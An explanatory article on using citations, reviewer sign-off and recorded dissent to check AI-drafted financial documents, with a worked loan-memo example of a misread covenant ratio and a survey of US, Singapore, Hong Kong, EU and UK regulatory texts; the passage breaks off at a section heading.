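# Citations, reviewer sign-off and recorded dissent for AI-generated material in financial decisions

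## What the three controls are and which errors they are meant to catch

Citations, reviewer sign-off and recorded dissent are three controls that a financial firm can apply when it uses a document drafted by generative AI to make a decision. Generative AI is software that produces new text, tables or code in response to instructions. The relevant systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), which learn patterns from very large bodies of text. A citation shows where a source supports a statement in the draft. Sign-off is a named person's recorded approval of the document for a stated use. A dissent record is a dated entry stating who disagreed with the document or the decision, why, and how colleagues responded.

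All three controls are older than AI. Auditors cross-reference their working papers to invoices and ledgers, banks ask for a second signature on a loan, and committees record objections in their minutes. But AI can now produce a polished draft in minutes, and checking it may take longer than writing it did. Because the controls take time, they make most sense for material outputs, meaning AI-drafted documents, or parts of them, that could change a financial decision if wrong.

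### What AI drafts, and how a draft becomes a decision

The documents vary widely. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists uses by department: credit memos in lending, research notes in investment, claim chronologies in insurance and, in corporate finance, commentary explaining why results differ from an earlier period or a plan. Among US brokerage firms, the most common use is summarising documents and extracting information from them, according to *GenAI*, a guidance page from FINRA, the body that oversees those firms. Even a summary can be a material output if an investment committee reads it instead of the original.

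AI developers now sell products for this work. The ten templates in Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* include agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) for drafting pitchbooks, the presentations investment bankers show to clients, and for producing month-end accounting reports. Quartz (2026) also listed credit memos among the tasks. OpenAI followed in September 2026 with ChatGPT for Financial Services. It connects company data from providers such as PitchBook to the GPT-6 Astra model (Lucy, 2026, *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers*).

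S&P Global's *Leveraging AI for Efficient Credit Memo Preparation* (2026) reports that, in an email survey of senior credit risk staff at 39 firms, 67% expected AI to make drafting credit memos significantly faster and more efficient. The sample is small, S&P Global markets a credit memo product, and the figure reflects expectations rather than measured savings. Banks still distinguish between preparing a decision and making it. Accounting advisers told Lugo (2026), for *Banks are using AI to review loans*, that banks give AI the routine work on a loan file but do not let it decide how much money to set aside for bad loans.

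Several people usually handle a credit memo. The drafter is the analyst who gives the AI system the borrower's accounts and instructions, and who is responsible for the draft it produces. A reviewer checks the draft against its sources. An approver with authority over loans of that size decides whether it goes forward. Larger loans then go to a committee, which discusses the memo and votes. The memo, approvals and minutes go into a file, which an auditor or bank examiner can later use to reconstruct what people knew. Small firms merge some of these roles.

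At each step, readers see less of the evidence. The drafter has the accounts open, while the committee may have only the memo, so an error the reviewer misses becomes harder to catch at each later step.

The software leaves most of this checking to people. According to Anthropic's page, users review and approve the work before anyone files it, sends it to a client or acts on it. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) examined the public code behind the agents and found the output described as "staged for human sign-off", but no systematic way to test whether the underlying documents support each statement in a note. Unless the firm adds another check, it relies on the sign-off alone to catch unsupported statements.

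### A loan memo with one wrong ratio

Suppose an AI system drafts a memo recommending that a bank lend a company $20 million. The memo makes about 50 claims. A claim is one checkable statement, such as a figure, a comparison or an assertion that the company did not disclose something. Fifty is a realistic number, because Luo and colleagues had four AI systems write 1,440 short investment memos, and each system averaged between 48 and 63 claims per memo.

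Of the 50 claims in the invented memo, 49 are correct. The incorrect one is that net debt, counting the new loan, will be $62 million, or 3.1 times earnings, which is within the covenant limit of 3.5. Net debt is what a company owes minus the cash it holds. A covenant is a promise in the loan agreement, here to keep net debt below a set multiple of annual earnings. Breaking it usually gives the lender the right to renegotiate or demand repayment.

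The AI system took its earnings figure, $20 million, from a presentation by the company's management. That figure is adjusted earnings: management had added back $4 million of costs that it regards as one-off. The loan agreement defines earnings as the reported figure, $16 million, with nothing added back. The two versions of the ratio are:

- on adjusted earnings, 62 ÷ 20 = 3.1
- on reported earnings, 62 ÷ 16 = 3.875, or about 3.9

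With earnings of $16 million, a limit of 3.5 times earnings allows net debt of $56 million. The company would exceed that by $6 million and breach the covenant at the first test.

The mistake is in the word "earnings", which means one thing in the presentation and another in the contract. It is easy to miss because the $20 million comes from a real document and the division is correct. Luo and colleagues designed their checking software not to treat a figure prepared under US accounting standards (GAAP) as interchangeable with one that a company has adjusted by its own method. They also warn that measures with similar names can rest on different adjustments. Many real covenants allow some costs to be added back, so a reviewer needs to check the definition in the agreement rather than rely on general knowledge.

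### Errors in AI drafts

The best-known error of language models is hallucination, which FINRA describes as generating inaccurate or misleading information and presenting it as fact. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026), a catalogue of risks and safeguards from members of the Fintech Open Source Foundation, explains that models produce text from patterns in their training data and have no separate store of verified facts to consult. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds relevant passages in a chosen set of documents and gives them to the model. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, because the model still combines those passages with what it retained from training. In one of the framework's hypothetical cases, a loan application summary includes a bankruptcy that never happened, leading the bank to refuse the loan.

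Outright invention is only part of the problem, and the loan memo contains none. Researchers have not agreed on one list of the other errors. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts wrong answers about company filings into thirteen types, and *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) lists fifteen types of error in financial documents. It is more useful for people designing controls to sort errors by what a checker must do to find them, which gives six kinds.

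- Invented source: the draft cites a filing, a clause or a press release that does not exist. A checker finds this by trying to look it up.
- Real source that does not support the claim: the document exists, but the passage says something else. Luo and colleagues describe models that swapped two adjacent rows of a table of company forecasts, or treated operating cash flow and free cash flow as the same thing. The 3.1 in the loan memo belongs here, since the presentation supports $20 million as adjusted earnings and gives no support to it as earnings under the covenant. The checker has to read the passage and compare meanings.
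- Wrong period or unit: a quarterly figure stands where an annual one belongs, or thousands become millions. The checker compares the labels on the figures.
- Faulty calculation: the inputs are right and the result is wrong, as with a growth rate that does not follow from the two years given. Mao and colleagues note that models calculate unreliably when they have no external tool to do it. The checker redoes the sum.
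- Omission: the draft leaves out a fact that bears on the decision. The checker has to go through the sources for what the memo lacks, which takes far longer than checking what it contains.
- Sound facts with an unsound conclusion: a memo might correctly report that one customer provides most of a company's revenue and then call that revenue secure. No source lookup exposes this. Somebody has to think about the argument.

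A single document can contain several of these errors. Luo and colleagues reprint a memo on Home Depot's fourth quarter that OpenAI's Codex agent wrote from the company's official documents. The memo repeatedly describes growth in comparable sales as "not disclosed", although the earnings release in the same folder gives an increase of 0.8%. It also puts net sales for the quarter at $39.7 billion but gives a larger figure for each of three product lines: $52.8 billion for building materials, $51.8 billion for decor and $48.6 billion for hardlines. These add up to $153.2 billion, close to the company's sales for the entire year, so the agent had evidently used annual figures for the quarter. The researchers' automated checker marked each of the three claims as partly verified, because one of the two figures in each matched a source. A person who compared the product-line figures with the quarterly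 total would have seen the problem without opening a filing.

### Citations

Citations are meant to catch unsupported factual claims. The useful form is the pinpoint citation, which identifies the exact page, table cell or paragraph that supports a claim, in a fixed version of the source. FINOS's *Providing Citations and Source Traceability for AI-Generated Information* calls for both an exact location and a fixed version. If a citation names only a 200-page annual report, the reader has to search it for the evidence, and a link to a page that someone has since revised may lead to a different number.

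A citation catches few errors unless someone checks it. Confirming that the source exists exposes only invented sources. A support check, which tests whether the cited passage says what the claim says, can also expose misread tables and wrong periods. Even then, as FINOS points out, a citation shows where a statement came from but does not guarantee that the source is accurate or current. Neither check catches omissions, because a fact missing from the memo has no citation to follow.

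An ordinary citation would miss the error in the loan memo. The AI system would cite the page of the management presentation that shows $20 million, and a checker would open it, find $20 million, and move on. To catch the error, the firm would have to treat "within the covenant limit" as a separate claim, with a pinpoint citation to the clause in the loan agreement that defines earnings. A checker who read that clause beside the presentation would see that the clause uses "reported" earnings while the presentation uses "adjusted" earnings.

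### Sign-off

Reviewer sign-off is meant to catch errors that take judgement to spot, such as an accurate but irrelevant figure, a missing risk, or a method that does not suit the borrower. It follows an old principle of financial control that one person prepares the work and another checks it, which banks call the four-eyes principle or maker-checker. For example, one clerk enters a payment and another releases it, so a mistake has to get past two people and anyone committing fraud needs an accomplice.

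When an analyst uses AI to draft material, it is unclear whether the preparer is the system alone or the analyst and the system together. If the system alone counts as the preparer, the analyst can check the draft, which saves a second person's time. But the analyst chose the documents and wrote the instructions, and is badly placed to notice their own mistakes there, such as leaving out the loan agreement. Treating both as the preparer is stricter, and safer for a large loan, because somebody else must then check the draft.

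A second person can still fail to check because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Psychologists who studied pilots and cockpit automation in the 1990s distinguished two forms of it. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine although other evidence at hand contradicts it, as when a credit reviewer accepts the figure of 3.1 with the loan agreement open on the desk. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as when a reviewer never thinks of the covenant's definition because it isn't flagged in the memo. Luo and colleagues, drawing on field research among accountants, add that professionals tend to concentrate on the parts of AI output where the system signals low confidence. Every sentence in a finished memo sounds equally sure, so reviewers have no such signals to guide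 them.

For this reason, a signature is weak proof that anyone checked the material. Evidence of review is a separate record of what the reviewer examined, found and changed. For the loan memo, a reviewer could divide 62 by 20, get 3.1, and sign in good faith. To catch the error, the reviewer would have to know that covenants carry their own definitions, open the agreement and divide 62 by 16 instead. The reviewer would then send the memo back, and the evidence of review would name the clause and show the ratio changing from 3.1 to 3.9.

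### Recorded dissent

A dissent record is meant to catch weak reasoning and doubts that somebody raised but nobody addressed. Unlike the other two controls, it does not find errors by itself, because somebody must already have a doubt to record. It can keep that doubt open until someone with authority has answered it.

Suppose a junior analyst has read the loan agreement and tells a colleague that the earnings figure looks high. The colleague replies that the memo has already been reviewed, and the committee never hears about the concern. For a dissent record to catch the error, the analyst would need a place to enter the objection with a name, a date and a specific reason, in this case that the covenant uses reported earnings, so the ratio is 3.9 against a limit of 3.5. The firm would also need a rule that the committee sees the entry and an answer to it before the vote. An objection this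 specific is much harder to dismiss than "leverage looks high", because the answer has to address the clause.

People can also still disagree after the error is corrected. Once everyone accepts 3.9, the bank could refuse the loan, cut it to $14 million (which would bring the company exactly to the limit), or agree to a looser covenant. The choice depends largely on whether the $4 million of costs really was one-off. A committee member who expects those costs to return every year has good reason to oppose a looser covenant, and citing last year's accounts can't prove that member right or wrong at the time of the vote.

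## What financial regulators require of AI-drafted material

Financial regulators mostly apply rules written before generative AI to the documents it drafts. None of the texts covered here requires all three of a pinpoint citation, a reviewer's sign-off and a record of dissent. A firm's obligations depend heavily on who will read the document, and much of what regulators have written about AI is guidance rather than law.

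A regulator can fine a firm for breaking a binding rule. Guidance describes what the regulator expects or considers good practice. A firm that ignores it does not usually commit an offence, but may face harder questions at its next examination. An industry standard binds only the firms that adopt it or promise a client to follow it.

### United States: brokerage firms

FINRA intends its rules to be technologically neutral, so they apply whether a person or a model wrote the document. It has no separate rulebook for generative AI.

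Rule 3110, which is binding, requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its own business, with written procedures. The rule also covers the review of correspondence and some internal messages, and it is unusually specific about how firms must document that review. The firm's record must identify the reviewer, the communication, the date and any action the firm took on a significant regulatory issue. Opening a message does not count as reviewing it. The record comes close to evidence of review, but a firm could comply without recording which figures the reviewer checked.

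Rule 2210, also binding, governs communications with the public and sorts them by audience. Suppose a firm uses AI to draft a short note recommending a bond fund. Its duties change with the mailing list:

- If the note goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, a registered principal (a manager with a supervisory qualification) must generally approve it before use.
- If it goes to 25 or fewer, it counts as correspondence. The firm must supervise and review its correspondence but need not approve each item in advance.
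- If it goes only to institutional investors, the firm needs written procedures for a principal's review, suited to its business.
- If it stays inside the firm, Rule 2210 does not apply, and any review falls under Rule 3110.

An investment memo for the firm's own committee therefore gets the lightest treatment, even if the committee is about to commit far more money than any reader of the retail note would. The rule was designed to protect investors from misleading material, not to protect a firm from its own bad memos.

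Rule 2210 also requires firms to keep information about the source of any statistical table, chart, graph or other illustration in retail and institutional communications. This covers a leverage ratio shown in a chart but not the same ratio stated in a sentence. Firms need not show the source information to readers. For research reports, Rule 2241 requires firms to have procedures reasonably designed to ensure that purported facts are based on reliable information. Neither rule requires firms to identify the page or table cell behind each claim.

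FINRA's annual oversight reports have less force. Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms Use of GenAI* (2025) notes that the 2026 edition, published on 9 December 2025, included a new section on generative AI. The section lists practices that firms "may want to consider", including a formal review before adopting a tool, tests of its accuracy, stored logs of prompts and outputs, a record of which model version the firm used and when, and regular human checks of outputs for errors or bias.

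Most of these practices concern the tool, whereas sign-off is a decision about one document. FINRA suggests human checks as part of monitoring whether a system still performs as expected, and a firm could do those checks by sampling. But a firm that samples 5% of its AI drafts each month may learn that the tool often confuses adjusted and reported earnings, and still send a committee a memo containing that mistake.

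The logs are more useful for examining an individual memo. In the loan example, an investigator could see from them that the analyst gave the system the management presentation but not the loan agreement, and so how the wrong ratio got into the memo. But a log of prompts and outputs doesn't connect each claim to a source passage, so someone reviewing the memo before the vote would still have to find the evidence.

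The 2026 report created no new rules. However, GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk* expects FINRA's examinations to look at how firms manage AI in practice, so firms have reason to take the report's suggestions seriously. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's analysis, also recommends training staff and giving them approved AI tools to reduce inconsistent or unsupervised use. Without an approved tool, an analyst may draft a memo in a personal chatbot account, leaving the firm with no log of the work.

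FINRA published its 2027 report on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) states that a quarter of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA's report singles out agents that complete tasks with "minimal or no human validation". These agents can drift beyond their intended task and compound their own errors. For example, an agent that picked the wrong earnings figure at the start of a loan memo could carry it into the ratio, the covenant test and the recommendation.

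The safeguards Almazora describes include limited system access, with none to trading, payment or account-modification systems, as well as detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. These safeguards restrict an agent's actions more than its writing. An agent with no access to the payment system can still write a memo that leads a committee to approve a bad loan. The 2026 report had come closer to addressing this problem by inviting firms to consider where a person should oversee an agent's work and how to track its actions and decisions.

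### United States: banks

A bank making the $20 million loan would answer for it to a banking regulator. The three federal banking regulators are the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. For fifteen years, their main text on checking computer-based analysis was guidance on model risk management, which the Federal Reserve issued in 2011 as letter SR 11-7.

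That guidance centred on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence, which can also help judge a reviewer of the loan memo. Someone whose bonus depends on closing the loan has little incentive to look for a covenant breach. Someone who has never read a loan agreement may not know where to look, and a junior analyst may find the breach but lack the standing to stop the memo.

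The 2011 guidance applied effective challenge to models, which it defined as methods that turn input data into quantitative estimates. A credit scoring formula clearly qualified, but a language model that writes several pages of prose was harder to classify, so banks could reasonably disagree about whether the guidance covered it.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the guidance and settled that question for now. The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, supersedes SR 11-7 and is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

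The new definition of a model is also narrower. It covers only "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. Dividing 62 by 20 would therefore fall outside the guidance, even if an analyst had done it by hand.

The guidance keeps much of the substance of effective challenge for models that remain in scope. The OCC describes principles for testing a model during development, checking whether its concept is sound, comparing its results with actual outcomes and assigning clear responsibilities. Banks should also validate models they buy from vendors. But the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A bank can still ask whether the reviewer of an AI-drafted memo has the incentive, competence and influence to challenge it, though the federal model guidance no longer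 gives it a reason to.

In April the agencies said they planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information on model risk, covering banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. Such a request gathers comments from banks and the public but imposes no duties by itself.

Despite the exclusion, the agencies' safety and soundness standards still apply to the loan itself. Under these standards, a bank should have loan documentation that lets it make an informed decision, and should consider the borrower's overall financial condition before committing to lend. A regulator can require a bank that fails these standards to submit a plan for correcting the problem. A memo that reports a covenant breach as compliance would be a poor basis for an informed decision, whether a person or an AI drafted it. The standards let the bank choose how to prevent such errors, including whether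 to use citations and who should sign the memo.

### Singapore

Singapore's AI risk management guidelines, by contrast, explicitly include generative AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued them on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that firms may tailor their approach to their own risks.

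The guidelines have two start dates, so accounts of them can seem to conflict. Sections 3 and 4 start on 7 October 2027, and Sections 5 and 6 on 7 October 2028 (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). Digital Policy Alert's policy timeline, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, lists oversight and risk management systems under the 2027 date. It lists requirements on staff, technical capability and life-cycle controls, which cover an AI system from development to retirement, under the 2028 date.

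Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk.

Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026) summarises MAS's consultation draft of November 2025. In the draft, MAS proposed that human oversight should account for automation bias and decision fatigue, the decline in people's judgement after many decisions in a row, and should include documented interventions and review processes. MAS placed these proposals among the life-cycle controls, the group that now has the 2028 date.

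A documented intervention, such as a reviewer's correction of the covenant ratio, could be valuable evidence of review. It is also closer to a dissent record than anything in FINRA's list, because it records a person overruling the AI system. But it may not capture disagreement between colleagues. If the junior analyst objects to the earnings figure and the reviewer doesn't change it, nobody has intervened and there may be nothing to document.

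The draft also called for AI development to be documented well enough for an independent reviewer or auditor to understand the system and potentially replicate its results. That documentation helps someone assess the drafting tool, but a committee member who wants to know where a particular number came from would still need a citation.

Under the draft, a financial institution remained responsible for the risks of third-party AI and was to test it in its own setting, including with its own data. Such testing could matter a good deal for credit memos. A vendor's demonstration might use standard loan terms, while a test on the bank's own agreements could reveal that the system ignores unusual definitions of earnings.

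It was less clear whether these controls would apply to ordinary summaries. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asian financial markets, asked in its consultation response why the draft excluded some uses of AI, including summarising research papers, from those it treated as part of a business process. It also pointed to a footnote suggesting that life-cycle controls might apply to the excluded uses anyway, and was unsure whether firms had to list these uses in their AI inventory.

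Whether rules cover internal tools matters most when a committee reads the summary instead of the paper. ASIFMA suggested putting AI that influences client decisions or regulated activities clearly in scope and treating internal or indirectly related tools more lightly. An internal credit memo fits neither group neatly, because no client reads it but the bank relies on it when lending. ASIFMA partly allowed for this by arguing that a tool's internal use should inform the risk assessment but not determine it.

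ASIFMA also objected to complexity as a main measure of risk, which the draft had combined with impact and reliance. ASIFMA has a good case where documents are concerned. Software that condenses a 200-page report into one page is a simple use of AI, but the danger comes from how far readers rely on that page.

Firms that want more practical help can use the handbook from Project MindForge, a collaboration between MAS and the industry. MAS published it on 20 March 2026, after work by a consortium of 24 firms that included banks, insurers and capital market companies. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026), the handbook gives detailed guidance on managing the risks of traditional, generative and agentic AI, accompanied by case studies from participating firms. On 24 March, the Association of Banks in Singapore published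 a separate handbook on guardrails for generative AI in banking. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* covers both handbooks.

Both handbooks are practical advice and create no legal duties. They appeared more than six months before the final guidelines, so a firm that based its procedures on the handbooks needs to compare those procedures with the October text. According to Tan, MAS intends to consult the industry on agents in 2027, which may lead to further guidance.

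### Hong Kong

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) gives the most direct instruction on reviewing AI text. In a circular of 12 November 2024 on generative AI language models, it classed as high-risk the use of a language model to give clients investment recommendations, advice or research. For these uses, a licensed firm should have a person check the output for factual accuracy before passing it on. The firm should also test whether the model's answers remain reliable when users word their prompts differently.

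The SFC's requirement applies to the document itself and must be met before the document is used, so it is closer to sign-off than the regular checks FINRA suggests. The SFC also names hallucination as a concern. It does not require pinpoint citations, but a reviewer can hardly judge factual accuracy without checking a source.

The high-risk category in the SFC's circular concerns material for investors or clients, so an AI-drafted memo that an asset manager uses only internally does not automatically fall into it. General expectations on senior management responsibility and model risk still apply to language models that firms use in their regulated activities. The circular is not legislation, but the SFC can consider a firm's failures when it decides whether the firm is fit to hold a licence.

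### European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding law, with penalties for breaches, but its human oversight provisions cover few of the documents discussed here because they apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. In finance, these include systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A memo on a $20 million company loan falls outside the credit category because the borrower is not an individual.

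Where the Act does apply, Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This resembles effective challenge, except that the authority here is to overrule the output of a system in use.

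An exception for AI that performs only a "preparatory task" before an assessment could plausibly cover a tool that just sorts an applicant's documents into folders. The exception does not apply if the system profiles individuals, which means automatically processing their personal data to evaluate matters such as their economic situation. An AI summary that describes an applicant as financially unreliable would be hard to present as only preparatory.

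The Act does not generally require a second reviewer. It requires at least two people to separately confirm identifications made by certain remote biometric systems, but has no such rule for credit scoring. A lender can therefore have one competent person oversee a credit scoring system and still comply with Article 14.

The Act's duties for credit scoring were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Lenders planning their controls should confirm the date in the current consolidated text.

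### United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, has chosen to apply its existing rules to AI. The most relevant for sign-off is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named executives responsible for parts of a firm. The FCA can act against a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

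This binding duty gives the executive in charge of lending a personal interest in being able to show how the bank checks its memos, though it does not require the firm to have someone approve each AI draft. Evidence of review would serve that purpose better than signatures alone. The House of Commons Treasury Committee thought firms needed more direction, and in January 2026 it urged the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on senior managers' accountability for harm from AI.

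Effective challenge is also more firmly established in the UK than in the new US guidance. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects certain larger banks to provide "ongoing, independent, and effective challenge" to how they develop and use models. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so a bank would find it harder to argue that a language model is exempt because it produces words rather than numbers. These are supervisory expectations, and they apply to the model rather than to every memo it drafts.

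### The FINOS framework

The regulators' texts leave much of the detail to firms. The FINOS framework, now in version 3, supplies some of that detail. Banks and technology companies contribute to it, and any firm can copy and adapt it for free. It is a voluntary industry standard, so no regulator can punish a firm simply for ignoring it.

The framework's main contribution is its entry on citations, which includes the exact location and fixed document version described earlier. Regulators mostly focus on accuracy, documentation or logs. A bank could copy the entry into its lending policy or write it into a software vendor's contract, which would give the vendor a legal duty that the framework alone does not create.

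FINOS also recommends collecting feedback from an AI system's users, which can reveal recurring faults. For example, an analyst might report that the system often misreads covenant definitions. The report would go to the people who maintain the system, and the loan committee might never see it.

### The control that regulators rarely mention

Regulators rarely mention recorded dissent, and none of the requirements described above obliges a firm to record dissent about an AI-drafted document. The closest provisions cover a person correcting a system or specialists challenging a model. Audit standards and rules for credit-rating agencies do address disagreement between people, but they were not written for AI drafts.

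Regulators give citations little more attention. They mention human review most often, but what they mean by it ranges from sampling a tool's output to approving a particular document before a client receives it.

| Authority and text | Sources for claims | Human review or approval | Recorded disagreement | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA, Rule 3110 | No specific requirement | Review of correspondence and some internal messages, with a record of reviewer and date | None | Binding |
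| FINRA, Rule 2210 | Source information for charts, tables and illustrations | Principal's prior approval of most retail communications | None | Binding |
| FINRA, 2026 oversight report | Prompt and output logs | Regular human checks of outputs | None | Guidance |
| US banking agencies, SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | Generative AI out of scope | Generative AI out of scope | Generative AI out of scope | Guidance, not enforceable |
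| US banking agencies, safety and soundness standards | Adequate loan documentation, with no citation format | Sound underwriting, with no set form of sign-off | None | Regulator can require a correction plan |
| MAS, AI guidelines (review terms from the 2025 draft) | Documentation of the AI system | Oversight that accounts for automation bias | Documented interventions, but no explicit record of dissent between colleagues | Guidance, phased in 2027 and 2028 |
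| SFC, 2024 circular | Check of factual accuracy, with no citation format | Human review before high-risk output reaches clients | None | Regulatory expectation |
| EU, AI Act, Article 14 | No pinpoint citations | Oversight by people able to reverse the output, for high-risk systems | None | Binding from its application date |
| UK, senior managers regime | No specific requirement | Named executives accountable for their areas | None | Binding |
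| UK, model risk principles | No pinpoint citations | Independent validation of models | Effective challenge to models | Supervisory expectation |
| FINOS, framework version 3 | Exact location in a fixed version of the source | User feedback on the AI system | None for individual decisions | Voluntary |

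## Deciding which outputs need the controls

A firm cannot give every AI draft citations, a reviewer and a dissent record, because drafting now costs far less than checking. Luo and colleagues estimate that generating one of their short investment memos cost about $1.50 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and about four cents with the cheapest model they tried. At two minutes a claim, a person would need 100 minutes to check a memo with 50 claims. The firm therefore has to decide which documents could do enough harm to justify the time. Regulators have partly decided this for client material, but largely leave internal documents to the firm's judgement.

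### Four questions to ask about a document

Four questions are enough to sort most documents. The analyst should answer them before drafting, because noting page references while the sources are open is easier than finding them afterwards.

1. What decision rests on the document? A summary that helps an analyst choose what to read matters less than one on which a committee will vote.
2. How large is the decision, and can the firm reverse it? What counts is how much the firm could lose before it could undo the decision. A manager can restore a budget cut next month, but a bank can't recall a loan just because it has found a mistake in its own memo.
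3. Would anything else reveal an error before it did harm? A wrong cash balance will probably come to light when the accounts team compares it with the bank statement. A wrong description of a contract may stay hidden until there is a dispute.
4. Will the text reach clients or the public record? The firm can publish a correction, but people may already have acted on the original.

The most serious answer should determine the tier, because averaging the answers would let a reassuring one offset an alarming one. For example, the $20 million loan memo never leaves the bank, but the loan is still large and hard to reverse. The first covenant test would reveal the wrong ratio, but only after the borrower had the money.

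The analyst can propose a tier, but someone who gains nothing from a quick approval should confirm it and note the reason in the file. If nobody knows yet how colleagues will use the document, the higher tier is safer.

### Three tiers

The light tier is for documents that stay inside the firm and that no financial decision depends on. Suppose an analyst asks an AI system to summarise a 40-page industry report to help decide whether to read it. A bad summary might waste the analyst's afternoon or lead them to skip a useful report. If the analyst later wants a figure from the summary for a credit memo, they should take it from the report itself.

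The standard tier covers internal decisions where the possible loss is modest and another process would reveal a mistake fairly soon. For example, an AI-drafted budget commentary might state that a department overspent on travel by $40,000 and recommend freezing trips. If the figure is wrong, next month's accounts should show it, and the manager can lift the freeze.

The full tier is for documents in which an error could cost the firm a large sum before anyone noticed it, and for financial claims that go to clients or the public record. It includes the loan memo, research notes for investors and passages in the annual report. Many firms already require a committee to approve loans or purchases above a set amount, and the same amount can serve as the threshold for this tier.

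| Tier | Citations | Sign-off | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Link to the source document | The user's own reading | No record needed |
| Standard | Pinpoint citations for the figures behind the recommendation | The analyst may act as reviewer, but notes which figures they checked | Objections go in the minutes or in comments saved with the document |
| Full | Pinpoint citations for every claim that could change the decision, with a support check of each | A reviewer who did not prepare the draft, with evidence of review | A dissent record, which the decision-makers see with an answer before they decide |

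If nearly everything goes in the full tier, reviewers will face a long queue of trivial documents. They are likely to skim, and they may skim the loan memo too.

### AI text in a human document

If an analyst writes most of a memo and pastes in two paragraphs from a chatbot, those paragraphs can still be a material output. The tier depends on the decision that rests on the whole memo, not on how much of the text came from AI. In the loan memo, the wrong ratio takes up a single sentence. The analyst can mark the pasted passages for the reviewer, but colleagues may delete the marks when they rewrite the text. In the full tier, it is therefore simpler to require the same citations whoever wrote the sentence.

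AI editing is harder to spot than AI drafting. When an analyst asks a model to reorder a table, the model might also change a figure. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured such errors with pairs of editing tasks in which the second should undo the first. In one pair, a model split an accounting ledger into a separate file for each type of expense, then had to recreate the original by merging the files in date order.

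Laban and colleagues tested three leading models of the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) on 52 kinds of document and found that they had corrupted an average of 25% of the content after 20 edits with no human correction. Earnings statements were among the kinds that models handled worse. The same models still scored between 94% and 97% after two edits, so one quick edit is much less risky than a long series. But the researchers describe the errors as sparse and severe, so a reviewer reading through the document could easily miss a serious one. Software that compares the edited file with the previous version will show every change with little effort.

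### Summaries that feed other summaries

A bank might use AI to summarise a company's filing, use that summary in a sector overview, and then use the overview in a credit memo. If staff classify each document separately, the original summary looks harmless. They should instead give it the tier of the most serious decision it contributes to. Since the summary's author may not know where it will be used, the bank also needs to require every full-tier document to cite the original filing rather than a summary.

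Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested what happens when models pass information along a chain. Each model restated a brief of twelve facts for the next, which saw only that version. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived six steps. A very small model kept between 61% and 82%, depending on the message format.

Zeng also inserted a wrong name halfway along the small model's chains. It was still there at the end of 83% to 100% of them, again depending on format. Nothing else in the brief could have revealed the right name, so no later step could have corrected it without going back to the source. Errors in many of a summary's figures also can't be corrected without the source.

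The strong model did well partly because it was told to pass on everything. A summary has to leave things out, and that seems to do more damage. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, had a model cut the management discussion in large US companies' quarterly filings to about 4% of its length. They then asked two other models whether the text supported a positive, neutral or negative view of the company. The models' answers based on the summary differed from their answers based on the full text in 31.5% of cases. When the models read the full text again, their answers changed in only 7%.

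The summaries mostly kept the headline results and dropped the caveats. Qualifying facts, such as comparisons and offsetting factors, made up 25% of the source but 9% of the summary. Restoring the missing context brought back the original view in 37% of the changed cases, compared with 16% to 19% when the same number of other facts were added. Asking the model to preserve caveats reduced the share of changed cases from 31.5% to 21.2%.

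The readers in this experiment were small AI models, so the percentages may not apply to an investment committee. Losing caveats could still plausibly cause the error in the loan memo. Dropping only a few words turns "adjusted earnings of $20 million, before $4 million of one-off costs" into "earnings of $20 million".

### Splitting and relabelling

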